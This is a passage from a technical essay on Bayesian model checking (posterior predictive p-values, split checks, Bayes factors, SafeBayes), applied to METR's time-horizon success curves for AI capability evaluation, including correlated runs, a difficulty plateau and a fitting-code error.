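$$p_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged. In the ten-task example, a learning rate of $\eta = 1/8$ would give 80 runs the weight of ten in the shared-rate model. The model's posterior standard deviation would rise from 5.5 points to 14, close to the 15 that comes from treating the tasks as a sample.

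Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with a method they call SafeBayes. It predicts each observation from the earlier ones, tries a range of learning rates, and keeps the one with the smallest total loss. The loss is an average over the log scores of individual parameter values,

$$\mathrm{E}_{\theta}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad -\log \mathrm{E}_{\theta}\big[p(y_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

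so a mixture of bad regressions gets no credit for imitating the truth. Choosing $\eta$ by the marginal likelihood fails, because that brings back the score that caused the problem. SafeBayes was far better than standard Bayes in the misspecified experiment and only slightly worse in the correctly specified one. In a longer version from 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that it can loosely be seen as a kind of prior predictive check.

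They admit that they chose the experiment "evilly". The effect shrinks if the easy points have a little noise of their own, and one widely used prior works until more than half the points are easy. A straight-line trend fitted to METR's log horizons also assumes equal noise at every date, but it has only two parameters, so there is much less scope for its posterior to go wrong. A learning rate also doesn't correct the model itself, and Jewson notes that a single rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once. For the regression data, letting the noise variance depend on the explanatory variables would address the fault directly.

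### The humble Bayesian

The best defence of Bayes factors accepts that models need checking. *The humble Bayesian* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2013) responds to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, which attacked the idea that a Bayesian needs only probabilities over models. Morey and colleagues agree with that criticism but want to keep those probabilities at the centre of inference. Their humble Bayesian checks her models and asks whether the statistical conclusions can reasonably support conclusions about the world.

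When a model fails a check, a natural next step is to add a broader rival and compare the two with a Bayes factor. This works well at first in the ten-task example. The check suggests the U-shaped prior, and the Bayes factor favours the new model over the separate-rates model by about 960 to 1. With equal prior odds, the separate-rates model's probability falls from almost 1 to about 0.001.

That lead is somewhat inflated because the analyst chose the value 0.1 after seeing the data. A fairer comparison would use a model with its prior spread evenly over several values fixed in advance, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. That model's marginal likelihood is at least a fifth of the U-shaped model's, so the Bayes factor is still at least 190. The comparison therefore adds to the check by showing that the repair improves predictions of the whole data set, not just the statistic that prompted it.

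**Who proposes the rival?** In this example a person did, after noticing which way the unanimous run sets departed from the model. The Bayes factor played no part until the new model existed. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, try to automate this step. They work on reconstructing underground rock from the travel times of seismic waves, where building a rival by hand may mean writing new physics software. Their method takes the existing model and lets its parameters vary from one observation to the next:

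$$p_Q(y_i) = \int p(y_i \mid \theta)\,dQ(\theta)$$

It fits the distribution $Q$ to predict the data well, then compares $Q$ with the ordinary posterior. With enough data from a correct model, both should settle on the same parameter value. If $Q$ stays spread out, no single value explains the data as well as a mixture of values does. In simulations, Liu and colleagues could use this comparison to detect that some sensors were not at the positions specified in the model.

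Applied to the shared-rate model, the method could show that success rates vary between tasks, but only if the analyst treats all the runs on a task as one observation. If each run is a separate observation, mixing over success rates has no effect, because a run whose chance of success is drawn at random is equivalent to one with the average chance. The method would then detect no problem, so the analyst still has to suspect that runs on the same task are related.

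The U-shaped model passes the check on unanimous run sets but fits the mixed ones less well. It predicts that about 42% of mixed run sets will split seven to one and only about 10% will split evenly. Both mixed run sets in the data split evenly, which has a probability of about 1% under the model. Two tasks are weak evidence, especially since the statistic was chosen after looking at them. But they might lead the analyst to try a three-way model, in which the AI always solves some tasks, never solves others and has an even chance on the rest. With a uniform prior on the three proportions, this model's expected number of unanimous run sets in ten new tasks is 7.7.

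The Bayes factor for the three-way model over the U-shaped one is only 1.3, so the data barely distinguish them, but their reliability estimates differ sharply. After eight passes out of eight, the chance of failure on the next run is 1.2% under the U-shaped model and about 0.15% under the three-way model, compared with 10% under the original winner. Another hundred runs on each of the four tasks that the AI always passed would help tell the two models apart, since the U-shaped model predicts about five failures in total and the three-way model fewer than one.

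The analyst cannot use model comparison to decide when to stop adding models. That decision depends on the checks and on what the evaluator wants to claim, and the humble Bayesian and Gelman would do much the same thing here. An evaluator without an adequate model could still report that the AI passed half its runs and that in eight of the ten run sets every run had the same result, since neither statement depends on a model. The evaluator would need the extra runs before claiming how often the AI fails at tasks it has so far always passed.

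## Whether a check that reuses the data can be trusted

An analyst who stops adding models once the checks pass assumes that the checks would have failed if something were badly wrong. Critics of posterior predictive checks doubt this because the analyst uses the same data to fit and test the model. The simulated data may resemble the real data mainly because the model was fitted to the real data.

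### P-values that cluster near 0.5

A p-value is calibrated if it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the model is correct, so 5% of values fall below 0.05 by chance. *Posterior Predictive P-Values* (Meng, 1994) showed that posterior predictive p-values vary less than calibrated ones and fall near 0.5 more often. A value of 0.2 might therefore be quite rare under a correct model, and an analyst who waits for a value below 0.05 could miss real faults. However, Meng also proved that a 5% threshold can reject a correct model up to 10% of the time, and *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) illustrates how that worst case can occur in practice.

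In 2000, Bayarri and Berger described data that seriously conflicted with a model but still gave a posterior predictive p-value of 0.409. The same year, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura traced the problem to correlation between the test statistic and the parameter estimates. In large samples, the p-values are calibrated if the statistic is independent of the estimates, but if the two are perfectly correlated, the p-value is 0.5 whether the model is right or wrong.

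*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) applies the criticism to a textbook example. In 1882 Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light takes to travel about 7.4 kilometres. Gelman and his co-authors had fitted a normal distribution to them and checked whether the middle of the data was lopsided. Their 200 simulations gave a p-value of 0.26, and they concluded that sampling variation could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues ran a million simulations and got 0.208. They argue that one cannot tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing how often a correct model would produce a value that low.

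### Why the sample mean always passes

In the most extreme case, the check cannot fail at all. Suppose $n$ measurements come from a normal distribution with known standard deviation $\sigma$ and unknown mean $\theta$, and the prior on $\theta$ is flat. The posterior is then centred on the sample mean $\bar y$:

$$\theta \mid y \sim \mathrm{Normal}\!\left(\bar y,\ \tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

For any given $\theta$, the mean of a simulated data set varies around $\theta$ with the same variance, $\sigma^2/n$. Adding the two sources of variation gives

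$$\bar y^{\text{rep}} \mid y \sim \mathrm{Normal}\!\left(\bar y,\ \tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

This distribution is symmetric around $\bar y$, so the simulated mean exceeds the real one half the time, and $p_B = 0.5$ for every data set.

A normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$ changes this only slightly:

$$p_B = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\rho)(\bar y - \mu_0)}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\sigma^2/n}}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

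Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the weight that the posterior mean gives to the data. As $n$ grows, $\rho$ approaches 1 and $p_B$ approaches 0.5. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* that this happens even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values make a normal model badly wrong. The check only measures how close the posterior mean is to the sample mean, which depends on the prior and the amount of data.

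### Why overall accuracy cannot test an ability parameter

An AI's overall accuracy has the same problem as the sample mean. In a Rasch model, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. Simulated totals therefore centre on the real total, even if the rest of the model is badly wrong. The shared-rate model from the ten-task example gives a p-value of 0.53 for the total of 40 passes, although it fails badly on unanimous run sets.

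METR's curve has a second free parameter for each AI, so maximum likelihood matches both the weighted number of passes and the weighted sum of log human times over the passed runs. Checking the typical length of the tasks an AI passed would therefore be as uninformative as checking its accuracy. Checking pass rates within bands of task length can still reveal a misfit, because two parameters cannot match them all. Accuracy becomes somewhat informative if a prior pulls the AI's ability towards those of other AIs, because the fitted model may then not match the observed weighted number of passes.

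In *The house is stronger than the foundations*, a post on Gelman's blog, Oliver Maclaren explains this with an idea from the statistician David Cox. Estimates of a model's parameters often depend on the data only through a few summaries, called sufficient statistics. The analyst can use those summaries for estimation and check the model against the remaining information in the data, which the estimation did not use. The Stan user's guide has an example in which counts vary more than a Poisson model allows. A check on the mean, the model's only parameter, gives a p-value of 0.49, while a check on the standard deviation gives zero.

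### Gelman and Greenland

Gelman does not think posterior predictive p-values need correcting. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, he published an email exchange with Greenland, an epidemiologist who thinks they do. Gelman reads such a p-value as the probability, under the fitted model, that a repeat of the study would give a more extreme result. Such a probability need not be uniformly distributed. Calibration matters to someone who wants to reject true models exactly 5% of the time, which is not Gelman's aim.

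Greenland replied that this does not answer the critics, who are concerned with how often the check warns when it should. He compared the check to testing a classifier on its training data, which exaggerates the classifier's accuracy. Greenland and Gelman also disagreed about whether the check uses the data twice. Gelman said that a conditional probability given the data uses them once. Greenland pointed out that $y$ appears twice in the formula, once to construct the distribution and once to choose the point on it.

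In their main example, the observation is 500, a value the prior made very unlikely. Suppose the prior for the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. Box's prior predictive check then gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, while the posterior predictive p-value is 0.49. Greenland would suspect a recording error or a serious mistake in the assumptions, and want to know about it before combining the data with the prior. Gelman answered that the posterior is fine for future inferences because the prior has almost no influence on it.

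Whether Gelman's answer is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to predict. In one case he gave, a model with a very weak prior on group-level parameters and plenty of data in each group predicts new data from those groups well but new groups badly. Similarly, an item response model with an absurdly wide prior on task difficulty could reproduce the results on METR's 228 tasks and still be useless for predicting results on a new task. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) concludes that the check's low power is desirable in one example and that the check seems inappropriate in the other.

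Gelman's reading works for a check that fails, because a large gap between simulated and real data is informative regardless of how the p-value behaves in repeated use. It is less useful for a check that passes. An evaluator who cites a pass as evidence that a model is adequate has to show that the check could have failed. Reporting a prior or recalibrated check alongside the posterior one, as Greenland proposes, would help with this.

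### Recalibrated and partial p-values

Hjort and colleagues recalibrate the p-value by simulation. They draw many data sets $Y$ from the prior predictive distribution, run the whole check on each, and find where the real p-value falls among the results:

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \Pr\big(p_B(Y) \le p_B(y)\big)$$

The recalibrated p-value is uniform by construction when the model and prior are correct. Computing it generally needs a simulation within a simulation, so a thousand simulated data sets can require refitting the model a thousand times. It also depends heavily on the prior. For the sample mean, $p_B$ falls steadily as $\bar y$ rises, so an exact recalibration reproduces Box's check and changes the 0.49 in the example above to 3 in 10 million.

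Moran and colleagues object that recalibration cannot add information that the original p-value lacks. When the data far outweigh the prior, the simulated p-values and the real one all concentrate at 0.5 and differ only by simulation noise. The recalibrated p-value is then uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

Bayarri and Berger's remedy, the partial posterior p-value, removes the test statistic's information from the fit. If $t$ is the observed value of the statistic, the partial posterior is

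$$p_{\text{partial}}(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,\frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(t \mid \theta)}$$

The analyst then simulates data from this distribution and compares them with $t$. The p-values are calibrated in large samples, and the method loses less data than setting a subset aside. But the analyst needs to know the distribution of the statistic for every parameter value, and must repeat the calculation for every new statistic. If the statistic contains all the information in the data about the parameters, as the sample mean does here, the fraction no longer depends on $\theta$. The partial posterior is then just the prior, and the method again becomes Box's check, which is unusable with a flat prior.

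### Split and holdout checks

Moran and colleagues instead fit the model to one part of the data, $y^{\text{obs}}$, and check it on the rest, $y^{\text{new}}$:

$$p_{\text{hold}} = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* and called it a single split check. Unlike a held-out score, it tests one model against an absolute standard. In the normal example with two equal parts and a flat prior, the gap between the two sample means has exactly the spread that the simulations predict, so the p-value is uniform. The normal model predicts that this gap shrinks as the samples grow, but with Cauchy data it does not, so with enough data the model almost always fails the check.

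Splitting the data leaves less for fitting the model, which can reduce the chance of finding a fault. The result also depends on how the data happen to be split, and statistics that need the whole data set can no longer be used.

Li and Huggins also found that more data doesn't always make a single split check more sensitive. If the fitted model matches the average value of the statistic, the chance of a two-sided p-value below 5% approaches

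$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{r}\right)$$

where $r$ measures how much more the results vary than the model assumes. If they vary twice as much, the check fails 33% of the time, no matter how large the data set. If they vary half as much, it almost never fails.

Li and Huggins propose a divided split check to catch such faults. The analyst divides the data into many blocks, runs a split check within each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. The number of blocks should grow slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. The check eventually detects any fault that makes the p-values non-uniform, but it needs a lot of data.

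### Which checks found the faults in simulations

Both groups simulated data with known faults and counted how often each check found them.

| Model and fault | Test statistic | Ordinary posterior predictive check | Split or holdout check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, Cauchy data | Mean | Missed it | Found it with enough data |
| Poisson model, counts with 201 times the assumed variance | Mean | Almost never found it | Single: found it about 90% of the time; divided: approached 100% |
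| Regression with 100 coefficients, 50 observations and a very wide prior | Scaled squared errors | Missed it | Found it |
| Groups with a skewed distribution of means | Upper quartile of group means | Much weaker | Much stronger |
| Observations within groups twice as variable as assumed | Average of the groups' upper quartiles | Stronger | Weaker, but still effective |

In the regression example, the recalibrated p-values also missed the fault. In the Poisson example, changing the statistic was enough to fix the ordinary check, which found the fault almost every time in large samples when it used the average of the squared or cubed counts. Most of the simulations in which the ordinary check failed used a statistic that the model fits closely, so they are stronger evidence against those statistics than against reusing the data. The advantage of a split check is that the analyst doesn't have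 to identify those statistics beforehand.

On Newcomb's measurements, the ordinary check and the single split check found partly different faults. Both gave small p-values for the 5th percentile. The ordinary check also flagged the 95th percentile, while the single split check flagged the standard deviation, for which the ordinary check gave a p-value of 0.94. Newcomb's data have only two extreme values, so the single split result probably depends on which half they landed in. The divided check found nothing, as one would expect with only 66 observations.

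### Splitting runs or splitting tasks

For a capability evaluation, the choice of split can matter more than the choice between an ordinary check and a split one. In the population behind the ten tasks, 80% of tasks are ones the AI either always solves or never solves. If the evaluator tests the shared-rate model by holding out half the tasks, the number of passes per task has 6.6 times the variance that the model assumes. Then $r$ is about 2.6, and with many tasks the model fails a check on overall accuracy about 45% of the time. If the evaluator holds out four of the eight runs on every task, the two halves agree much more closely than the model predicts, and the model almost never fails the same check.

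When a check uses held-out data, the simulations have to match how the data were split. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) shows that a check on new data is uncalibrated if the simulations keep the hidden variables estimated for the old data, because this leaves out variation between samples. An evaluator who holds out whole tasks must therefore simulate new task difficulties instead of reusing the fitted ones.

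Leave-one-out methods are a compromise that sets aside less data. In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) find the percentile of each observation in the distribution predicted from all the others. Under a good model these percentiles should be nearly uniform. But they are not independent, because the fits share almost all their data, and this makes standard tests of uniformity reject too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari developed tests that allow for the dependence. They also found that the problem shrinks when the effective number of parameters is small relative to the number of observations, and ordinary percentiles then give much the same answer. This finding applies to checks on individual observations, but not to checks on a total such as overall accuracy, which a single parameter can match in a data set of any size.

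### Checking one model with another model's data

Models with quite different structures may all pass the same check, even a calibrated one, so a pass may be only weak evidence for any one of them. *Posterior Predictive Null Checks* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2021) proposes simulating data from one fitted model and running another model's check on them. If data simulated from model B pass model A's check, then passing that check is no reason to prefer A to B.

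Moran and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered in three clusters, fitted by models with one to four clusters. All four models pass their own checks, because even a single cluster can be made wide enough to cover the data. But data simulated from the one- and two-cluster models fail the three-cluster model's check, while data simulated from the three-cluster model pass the four-cluster model's check, so an analyst who prefers simplicity would choose three clusters. In a study that scored the temperament of 169 infants, the same procedure favoured two groups. Bayes factors were inconclusive there, but they were calculated with the harmonic mean of the likelihood, a method known to be unstable.

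The posterior predictive null compares models with each other, so two models that share a fault can pass each other's checks. It also has no fixed threshold for deciding when two sets of simulations are similar enough. The check can still help an evaluator choose what to measure. In the ten-task example, the U-shaped and three-way models predict almost the same number of unanimous run sets, so each would pass the other's check on that count. But they give different probabilities that a mixed run set splits evenly, about 10% and 28%. Mixed run sets would therefore help to distinguish the two models, while more unanimous ones would do so only slowly.

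### With enough data, every model fails

A more sensitive check is also more likely to reject a success curve over a trivial error. Suppose a curve predicts a 60% pass rate for some band of task lengths and the true rate is 58%. With 200 independent runs, the expected gap is about 0.6 standard errors, which is too small to notice. With 20,000 runs, the same two-point error produces an expected gap of 5.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value below one in ten million.

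The evaluator should therefore work out how much the misfit changes the reported quantity. If an AI passes 48% of tasks at the length where the curve predicts 50%, and the slope $\beta$ is 0.6, the true 50% horizon is about an eighth shorter than the estimate. That error is small compared with the factor of 1.5 by which reasonable curves differ for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and Huggins suggest that a single split check's weak response to small deviations may be an advantage, since small deviations are almost inevitable. But this insensitivity is a poor substitute for a stated tolerance, because the check can also miss errors that matter.

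### Trying many statistics

An analyst who can choose any statistic can also easily find a failure by chance. With 20 independent, calibrated checks on a correct model, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. An analyst can also try statistics or random splits until the model passes. Gelman replies that the checks describe the fit and are not meant to decide anything, but this addresses neither problem when people use a p-value to accept or reject a published horizon.

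As a safeguard, an analyst can fix the list of statistics and the data split before seeing the results, or explore one part of the data freely and test any findings on the rest. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) proposes checks whose p-values are uniform for any amount of data, apart from errors in computing the posterior. An analyst who revises a model repeatedly can then divide a fixed total false-alarm probability among the rounds, for example 1% for each of five rounds.

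Evaluators can also run the AI again, which few social scientists can do with their subjects. New runs on the same tasks would show whether an excess of unanimous run sets was due to chance. Checking whether a plateau between two and thirty minutes is real would require new tasks, because the plateau could come from the particular tasks in that range.

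## What checks have found in METR's time-horizon model

METR publishes the results of its runs, so other researchers can test the success curve behind its time horizons. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AIs on all 228 tasks and compared four models:

- METR's original curve, with a separate horizon and slope for each AI.
- A curve with a separate horizon for each AI but one slope for all of them. Alexander Barry of METR had tried this in March 2026. Nguyen and Fithian use it as their baseline because it predicts held-out results better than the original.
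- Model 1, which lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time.
- Model 2, an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and repeated runs can be correlated.

Barry's note covers a wider range of curves for single AIs and also examines errors in the human times.

### Repeated runs agree too often

Both of METR's curves treat runs as independent once human time is known. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian calculated what share of run sets would be unanimous (all passes or all failures) if the baseline's fitted success probabilities were correct. The expected share was about 60%, but the actual share is 83%. The expected share is high even with independent runs because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given AI. For example, eight independent runs that each have a 95% chance of success all pass 66% of the time.

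This predictive check simulates from the fitted values, so unlike a full posterior check it ignores uncertainty about the parameters. That uncertainty can't explain the gap. With 26 AIs and 228 tasks there are up to 5,928 run sets, so the simulated share would vary by less than one percentage point. If the runs were independent, more than a thousand of them per AI would also determine each curve quite precisely. The curve isn't fitted to the number of unanimous run sets, so using the same data for the fit and the check doesn't help the model pass.

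One of Barry's alternative curves does allow for agreement between runs. It uses a beta-binomial model, in which the success probability varies around the curve's prediction $p$ with variance $0.1\,p(1-p)$. When $p = 0.5$, this model gives eight runs a 4.5% chance of all succeeding or all failing, but GPT-5's run sets were unanimous on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. The variance is therefore far too small, and matching the observed figure would take a multiplier of about 0.7 instead of 0.1.

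A related check looks for errors that several AIs or several tasks share. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec subtracted the METR curve's predictions from the observed success rates and calculated how the differences correlate. He found groups of AIs with correlated errors, and groups of tasks too. He then fitted his own model, which splits a task into steps that must all succeed and gives each task its own effect. The groups of AIs no longer appeared, probably because a task that is unusually hard for its length is hard for many AIs at once. The groups of tasks remained, and Ududec said his model might still be misspecified.

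### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of the AIs that attempted it and plotted the estimates against human time. Difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with log human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

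They also plotted pass rates by task length for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The pass rates level off in the same region, but the baseline's curve passes through this plateau without leveling off. Most of the misfit is in AIs from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the baseline and the two new models give nearly the same curves.

A plateau makes the horizon hard to locate. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time at some task length, but the fitted curve gives it a 55% chance. This error moves the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.4 where the slope $\beta$ is 0.6, and by a factor of 5.3 on a plateau where the slope is 0.12. Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for some of the six AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also note that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have fairly similar chances of success at every task length.

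The plateau in this suite may exist because AIs find most 2-minute and 30-minute software jobs about equally hard, or because METR happened to choose some unusually hard short tasks and some unusually easy longer ones. More runs on the same tasks cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Two repairs

Model 1 replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible function $f$:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

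Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and $f$ is a monotone spline, a smooth, never-decreasing curve built from cubic pieces. All AIs share the same $f$ and $\beta$.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that some kind of monotone spline would be better than the logistic curve. He gave several reasons for not using one, including that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI, and it did not beat the shared-slope curve. Sharing one spline across AIs solves the parameter problem, since Model 1 needs only about 30 parameters for 26 AIs, compared with 52 for METR's original curve.

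Model 2 adds variation between tasks of the same length. Task $i$ has a difficulty

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi_{F(i)}$ is an effect shared by the task's family and $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to the task alone. The log odds of success are then $\alpha_j - \beta\theta_i$ on average. Each AI's actual success probability on a task varies around that prediction, which gives repeated runs a correlation $\rho$. Two AIs of equal ability can therefore differ on a particular task, with one passing every run and the other failing every run. The correlation also reduces the weight of tasks with many runs, because the extra runs are partly redundant. To get a success curve from this model, Nguyen and Fithian average over the possible difficulties of a new task from a new family.

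### Twelve held-out scores

To score the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They used four scores: the log score, the Brier score and two "elementary" scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For a horizon at success rate $q$, the elementary score for one run is

- $q$ if the AI fails a task shorter than the horizon,
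- $1-q$ if it passes a task longer than the horizon, and
- zero otherwise.

At $q = 0.8$, the penalty for an unexpected failure is four times the penalty for an unexpected success. If the true chance of success on a task is $p$, the average penalty is $q(1-p)$ for placing the task below the horizon and $(1-q)p$ for placing it above. The first is smaller exactly when $p$ is greater than $q$, so the true horizon gives the lowest average penalty. Nguyen and Fithian average the score over nearby values of $q$ because it is noisy at any single value.

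They calculated each score with three weightings, making 12 metrics in total. The weightings count tasks equally, count families equally, or use METR's compromise between the two. Both new models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 metrics, and the baseline had beaten METR's original curve on 11. Every metric uses the same runs, so these results aren't independent. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26.

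All 12 metrics measure only the success curve. For a given curve, they would be the same whether runs were independent or perfectly correlated, so they are no evidence that Model 2 has the right correlation. Nguyen and Fithian give the expected share of unanimous run sets only for the baseline. Simulating run sets from Model 2 and counting the unanimous ones would test its correlation.

### Horizons that behave like ability scores

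Model 2 changes some horizons a good deal, but its ability estimates $\alpha_j$ closely match the logarithms of METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found an $R^2$ of 0.996 after rescaling the estimates with two constants.

In the baseline, an AI's log horizon is $\alpha_j/\beta$. In Model 2 it is $f^{-1}(\alpha_j/\beta)$, because the ability has to be converted back into human time through the uneven curve $f$. Each ability depends on results across the whole suite, and the plateau covers only part of it, so assuming a straight line barely distorts the abilities but does distort the horizons when METR converts abilities into minutes.

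METR's figures can therefore measure relative ability well even where they misstate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities themselves when the conversion to human time is in doubt. Such a plot would not use the familiar units of time, so it could not support the claim that an AI can handle tasks of a particular length.

Individual horizons can also have sizeable errors despite a high $R^2$, because METR's figures cover a wide range. If the log horizons have a standard deviation of four doublings, an $R^2$ of 0.996 corresponds to a typical error of a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%.

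### Failures on very short tasks

For the most capable AIs, the shortest tasks cause a bigger problem. METR's curve gives these AIs almost no chance of failing a very short task, but they occasionally do. Barry measured the effect by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved Claude Opus 4.6's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell because the fitted curve could be much steeper with no failures on short tasks to fit. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, which implies that the slope $\beta$ rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. A steeper curve also drops faster beyond the tasks that Opus 4.6 usually passes, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The same change had no large effect on other AIs' 50% horizons, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the upper end of the suite's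 task lengths.

Kwa describes the same rigidity from the other direction, noting that better results on tasks an AI passes only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon. He also argues that the present suite can't measure 99% horizons, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of tasks were faulty, no AI could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

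Barry then tried 11 alternatives on Opus 4.6. Some cap the success rate just below 100%, some have thicker tails, and some follow local averages without assuming a formula. Estimates from the reasonable ones differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To compare predictions, he left out one task family at a time for each AI, and the shared-slope curve had the lowest error on both of his measures. His figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under that curve, some 30% below METR's published 11 hours 59 minutes.

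### The regularisation error

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code. Instead of maximising the likelihood, the code had been choosing $h$ and $\beta$ for each AI to maximise

$$C\sum_i w_i\big(S_i\log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\big) - \beta^2$$

where $S_i$ is the AI's pass rate on task $i$, $p_i$ is the fitted probability, $w_i$ is the task's weight and $C$ was set to 10. The $\beta^2$ penalty favoured shallow curves. The corrected code sets $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

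A shallower curve lowers every AI's 80% horizon, but its effect on the 50% horizon depends on the AI's ability. A strong AI passes most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. For a weak AI, flattening moves the crossing to shorter tasks. The mistake therefore widened the gap between the 50% horizons of weak and strong AIs.

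**Which method could have caught it?** A simple comparison of the fit with the data would have worked. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - S_i)\log t_i = \frac{2\beta}{C}$$

Under maximum likelihood the right-hand side is zero, so the typical length of the tasks an AI passed can't test the shape of the curve, but it is a very good test of the code. With the penalty in place, the fitted curve predicted for every AI that it would pass longer tasks than it had, and this mismatch involved no sampling noise. Simulating results from a curve with a known slope and running the code on them would also have exposed the mistake, because the estimated slopes would have been too shallow on average.

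Plotting pass rates against task length would have been less conclusive. The plot could have shown that the curves were too shallow, but failures on very short tasks also flatten the curves, so an analyst could easily have attributed the shallow slope to those failures.

Held-out scores would probably not have revealed the mistake. Barry scored the penalised and corrected curves in the same comparison, and they did similarly well. A slightly wrong slope does little harm to predictive accuracy when most tasks are far from an AI's horizon. A Bayes factor could have compared the two versions only if someone had already noticed the penalty in the code and treated it as a prior worth testing.

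### What a ranking would have found

METR's own candidates for the success curve were two logistic curves, one with separate slopes and one with a shared slope. Ranking them by held-out score is useful because it shows that the shared slope predicts better, but the two curves share most of their faults.

| Fault | What a check shows | What ranking METR's two curves shows | Effect on 50% horizons |
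|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs are correlated | 83% of run sets are unanimous, against about 60% expected | Nothing, because both assume independence | Mainly affects precision, which METR's bootstrap already allows for |
| Difficulty is flat from 2 to 30 minutes | Curves miss the pass rates of mid-strength AIs | Nothing, because both assume a straight line | Some move outside METR's 95% intervals; the strongest AIs barely change |
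| AIs fail some very short tasks | Success rates stay below the curve's near-certainty | A preference for the shared slope, without the reason | 12 to 9 hours for Opus 4.6 in Barry's test |
| The code penalises steep slopes | Fitted passes are on longer tasks than real ones | Nothing, if both curves carry the penalty | Correcting it lowered recent AIs' horizons by up to 20% |

A Bayes factor between the two curves could have been misleading, because correlated runs exaggerate the evidence. Suppose that, with one run per task, separate slopes improve the log-likelihood by 30. For 5,928 results, BIC's penalty for 25 extra slopes is about 109, so BIC favors the shared slope. If there were instead eight runs per task and they always agreed, the improvement would rise to 240 but the penalty only to 135. BIC would then favor separate slopes by 105 log units, although the extra runs contain no new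 information. An analyst would need to account for the correlation before trusting that comparison.

Ranking is much more useful when it includes the right candidates. A comparison of full likelihoods would detect the correlated runs if one of the models allowed for them, as in the ten-task example. The held-out scores also support Model 1's account of the plateau. But the result also depends heavily on the details of each candidate. Barry's separate splines failed earlier because each AI's spline had too little data, and someone could have mistaken that result for evidence that a straight line was good enough.

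### Noise in the human times

Every model so far treats the recorded human times as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest AIs.

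A predictive check cannot distinguish an error in a task's recorded time from a task that is unusually easy for AIs. If a 2-hour task is recorded as taking 6 hours, AIs will pass it more often than the curve predicts, just as they would if it really took 6 hours but was easy for AIs. Model 2's task effect accounts for both cases. A Bayes factor cannot distinguish them either, because every candidate model uses the same recorded times.

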